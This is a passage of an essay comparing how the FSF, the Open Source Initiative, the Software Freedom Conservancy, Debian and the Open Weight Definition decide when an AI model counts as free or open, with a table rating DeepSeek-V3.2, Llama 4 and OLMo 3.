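The FSF does not appear to have answered this problem. It returned to the settlement in November 2026, when Sean O'Brien's *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?* (2026) compared Anthropic's more than seven million unauthorised copies with the academic articles that the activist Aaron Swartz downloaded. Prosecutors charged Swartz in 2011, and he risked decades in prison. O'Brien calls on companies to give users "true freedom and control" but does not explain how they could lawfully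 share other people's books.

The FSF could stay consistent by accepting that such a model remains nonfree until its developer retrains it on works that anyone may share. The medical excuse would hardly apply, since a general-purpose chatbot does not do one specialised job and Anthropic's software is not free. The March demand would then describe what freedom requires, and Anthropic could meet it only with a different model. This would disappoint anyone hoping that today's largest models will become free, but the FOSDEM speakers had already said that it was all right if some systems couldn't be.

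Training a model only on freely licensed works would still leave unanswered a question from FOSDEM about licences that require credit to the author. The botanical society could easily list the photographers alongside its 10,000 photographs. It is less clear whether it must also credit them in the parameter file, or each time the phone program names a plant, since every photograph has slightly influenced the result. Another listener suggested training on texts whose authors have waived their rights or, at most, ask for credit, because users need to be able to change the texts. The speakers said they had heard the same suggestion from others and were considering it.

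## How the FSF's position differs from other definitions of free or open AI

Several other organisations have tried to define free or open AI. All of them want users to be able to download, change and share a model's parameters, and most also want the source code to be free. They differ mainly over the training data.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the definition of open source that much of the software industry relies on. In October 2024 it released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). The Open Source Initiative took the OSAID's four freedoms from the FSF's definition of free software. A developer who wants to meet the OSAID must release:

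- the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under licences that the OSI approves;
- the parameters, under terms that the OSI approves;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The description must cover all the data, including any that the developer can't share. The developer must explain where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list where to get any data that is public or for sale.

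The Open Source Initiative's definition does not require developers to supply the data itself. It only requires them to list any data that others may legally copy, change and pass on, although the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says they must share such data. A developer who followed the definition exactly could publish links to the data, and users would lose access when the links died.

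Suppose the botanical society took its photographs in private gardens whose owners won't allow publication. It could release the programs, the parameters and a full account of how its members chose and labelled the pictures. The classifier would be open source under the OSAID but nonfree under the FSF's criteria. A user might learn from the account that one member labelled all the ferns, but couldn't find the 300 wrong labels and would have to photograph and label other ferns.

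The OSI argues that training data is not source code. Anyone can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from the code people wrote, but a model acquires its abilities during training, which even its creators struggle to repeat exactly. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for the OSI also suggested that the code for training and data processing matters more for modifying a system than the data does.

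The OSI also worries that if it required the data, open source AI would become a small niche and could hardly exist in medicine or anywhere else the law lets developers train on data but not share it.

A participant on the Open Source Initiative's forum explained that the EU, Japan and Singapore have exceptions that let developers copy works to train AI, but the EU's exceptions do not let them publish the copies. The participant added that using only public domain works does not fully solve this, because copyright differs between countries. The first version of Mickey Mouse is in the public domain in the United States but still under copyright in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. Someone who copies a work must follow the law where they copy it, while someone who publishes it online must follow the law wherever people can download it.

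The FSF could accept all of this and still call the result nonfree, as it does with the hospitals' model. On the same forum, the Debian developer Sam Hartman suggested that much of the disagreement arises because people rank the freedoms differently. He mainly wanted to use and modify language models, which required the parameters. A researcher who mainly wants to understand a model has more reason to demand the data. The FSF doesn't rank the freedoms in this way.

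### Critics who call the data source code

The best-known critics of the OSAID also want the data released, but for a different reason from the FSF's. FOSS Force reports that Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible" because it allows training data, mechanisms and development to be secret. He is right that the data can stay private, but his complaint about mechanisms is harder to understand, since the definition requires developers to publish all their training code. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, thinks no new definition is necessary. He would apply the old one to both the system's software and its training data, which he regards as the model's source code.

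The FSF does not call training data source code. If it did, a hospital's model released without the X-rays used to train it would be nonfree software. The FSF could then no longer excuse the hospital, because it never excuses nonfree software in this way.

On 1 February 2025, the day before the FSF's talk at FOSDEM, Zoë Kooyman joined a panel there on when an AI system is free or open. She said the FSF did not support the OSI's conclusion. She respected the work behind it, but saw no reason for the FSF to adapt its beliefs just because the OSI had wanted to publish a definition. She also found it hard to accept a text as a definition when its supporters already expected to change it.

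Ciarán O'Riordan, who works on free software policy at OpenForum Europe, defended the OSAID on practical grounds. The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for free and open source AI, and Meta was telling members of the European Parliament that its Llama models were open source. With the OSAID, he could at least show that Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek were not open source. He still called the section on unavailable data the definition's weak link and expected it to change, perhaps drastically.

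Another panellist, Julia Ferraioli, replied that people would treat version 1.0 as final, and that whatever met it would count as open source AI for the foreseeable future. Her prediction has been more accurate so far. Version 1.0 was still in place two years later, when the OSI held the first of a series of meetings about its future (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

### The Conservancy's ideal system

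The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, described an ideal instead of a minimum standard. It convened a committee in 2022, after GitHub announced Copilot, and published the committee's statement on 25 October 2024, three days after the FSF's. *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) argues that minimum standards lead to a "race-to-the-bottom", because companies want approval for whatever they already produce.

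The statement covers only systems that help people write programs. In the ideal system, all the software, parameters, training settings and training data are available under a free licence, and anyone can find the training data on the internet. The ideal system also helps users work out which licences apply to its output, since models sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word.

This matches the FSF's position on data. But the committee also wants people to use the ideal system only for writing free software. If a developer put that condition in a licence, the FSF would have to call the system nonfree, as it does with "Responsible AI" licences. The committee may have meant this as a hope rather than a licence term, since it wrote that the statement was "not intended to be prescriptive nor definitional".

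The Software Freedom Conservancy's interim advice to programmers from June 2026, *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, supports people who refuse to use LLM-backed systems at all. It also accepts using proprietary ones as "an appropriate strategic compromise" when they can greatly speed up improvements to free software. The Conservancy considers writing proprietary software antisocial, but treats using it as a tactical decision that depends on the facts. It points out that free software developers have relied on proprietary tools for nearly fifty years. It admits that no system yet meets its ideal, and asks people with the right skills to make better systems a high priority.

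The Conservancy's position is more permissive than the FSF's 2024 excuse, which applies only if the application's software is free and its job is vital for society. A proprietary coding assistant fails the first condition, however useful it is. The position is also broader than GNU's early justification for using nonfree compilers, which covered only building a free replacement, because the Conservancy would accept a proprietary assistant for improving any free program, such as a calendar.

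### Debian's abandoned vote

Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, accepts only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines into its main archive. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed a vote on models that have a free licence but come without their original training data or training program. His proposal would have kept such models out of the main archive, and Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight seconders for it.

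Zhou's main argument, in the rationale that Debian published, was that users need more than the parameters to make some kinds of changes to a model. For example, someone may need to replace the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model processes, to support a new language. Other examples are changes to the model's structure and to the length of text it can handle at once. Zhou argued that if Debian treated fine-tuning as the only way to modify a model, it would exclude the few users who can improve one at a deeper level.

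Of these examples, changing a model's structure supports the argument better than extending the length of text it can handle. Developers often extend that length by training the existing parameters further on long documents, which need not come from the original data. But a plant classifier's existing parameters won't fit a much smaller version for old phones, so anyone who wants one needs a large set of photographs to train it.

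Hartman drafted an alternative in the Debian mailing list's *Proposal Alternative* (2025). He argued that training costs so much that developers often prefer to modify the model itself, even when they have the data. He would have accepted a model without its data if its own developers also changed it by incremental training and kept no better form for themselves. The botanical society's parameters would not be enough, because the society goes back to its photographs to correct the ferns. If it had lost the photographs, the parameters might pass. Hartman's rule depends on whether the developer has an advantage over users, while the FSF is concerned with whether users have what they need.

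When another developer objected that nobody can know what is inside a model without its data, Hartman replied on the Debian mailing list that the guidelines had never centred on inspection. Debian had even accepted machine code as the preferred form for modification in some cases.

Aigars Mahinovs went further with the OSI's concept of data information. In the Debian mailing list's *Draft* (2025), he proposed treating the description of the data as the real source code and the data as an intermediate product. That might work for a list of web pages with exact versions, as long as the pages stay online. It does not work for the botanical society, because nothing can turn a description of 10,000 photographs into the photographs the way a compiler turns source code into a program.

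Zacchiroli (2025), a computer science professor and Debian developer, made the most convincing contribution in a reply to Mahinovs. He agreed that people will make most changes to large models by starting from the parameters. But he argued that the most general way to modify a model requires the full dataset and training process, and that the data still has value even if few people can afford to use it this way. Debian could still debate how much to require. His position is close to the modest version of the FSF's argument, though he did not conclude that the data must always be free.

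Zhou withdrew his proposal in May 2025. He explained in *withdrawing Proposal A* (Debian mailing list, 2025) that people with other views had had too little time to prepare, and that nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. Hartman also withdrew an option on 8 May so that Debian would not accidentally hold a vote it wasn't ready for (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025).

One affected package would have been GNU Backgammon, which uses a small neural network and has been shipped by Debian since 2001. Pappacoda (2025) notes in *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* that nobody worried about its parameters for more than twenty years. According to a message on the Debian mailing list, Zacchiroli found that the training data was apparently available but had no declared licence.

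In a November 2025 talk, Pappacoda treated the question as still open. Debian voted on AI in August 2026, but the vote was about whether contributors may use language models in their work. Developers rejected a ban, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*.

### The Open Weight Definition

The Open Weight Definition avoids the dispute over data by not using the name "open source". The Open Source Alliance unveiled a draft in January 2025, according to Bridgwater (2025), in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*. Its ten criteria are adapted from the Open Source Definition. Developers must provide the parameters in the form that people use, and must let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. They don't have to release the training data or the training code.

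OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* reserves "open weight" for models whose data is unavailable or lacks a suitable licence, because its supporters agree with Perens that the data is the true source of a model. They want to protect the meaning of "open source" and to let governments, companies and universities know what they are getting. Users can tell from the label that they may run the model for any purpose and train it further, which they can't tell from "nonfree". On the FOSDEM panel, Kooyman nevertheless defended having only two categories.

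The Open Source Initiative (OSI) regards open weights as progress but not enough. On its page about open weights, it argues that outsiders who have only the parameters can't trace the source of a bias and can do little more than superficial fine-tuning. The FSF could make much the same argument against the OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) when a developer withholds data.

### Three releases compared

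Three releases from 2025 show how much the standards differ in practice. DeepSeek published the parameters of DeepSeek-V3.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but not the training data. Meta's terms for Llama 4 forbid certain uses and, like those for Llama 2, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 with its parameters, code and training data. Terms can change between versions, so any verdict applies only to these releases.

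| Release | OSAID 1.0 | Open Weight Definition | Debian's withdrawn proposal | FSF's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fails | Passes | Not allowed in the main archive | Nonfree |
| Llama 4 | Fails | Fails | Not allowed in the main archive | Nonfree |
| OLMo 3 | Probably passes | Passes | Unclear | Nonfree |

Of the three FSF verdicts, only the one on Llama is based directly on an FSF statement. A few months before Llama 4 came out, Kooyman told the panel that Llama's licence was nonfree on any interpretation. The other two FSF verdicts are inferences from its criteria. The OSAID column is partly based on trials in 2024, in which OSI volunteers passed an earlier OLMo and failed Llama 2, though the OSI does not regard those results as certifications. The remaining verdicts are inferences from the texts.

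OLMo 3 is the hardest case to classify, because anyone can download its training data, but much of that data is text from the web. The institute released the collection under the ODC-BY licence, which covers rights in the collection as a whole and not in each text, so the licence can't give users permission to change and republish a journalist's article. In practice, a user with enough computing power can inspect the data, remove articles and retrain the model, which is most of what the FSF wants users to be able to do. But the FSF requires all the training data to carry the four freedoms, so the model appears to be nonfree.

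Debian's proposal was unclear on this point. In a reader's comment on *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025) observed that data can be public without having a free licence, and that Zhou's text did not settle whether a model trained on such data could enter the main archive.

Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, has the same problem. Its developers published scripts for rebuilding the training data, which excludes websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. But not opting out doesn't give everyone permission to change and republish a website's text.
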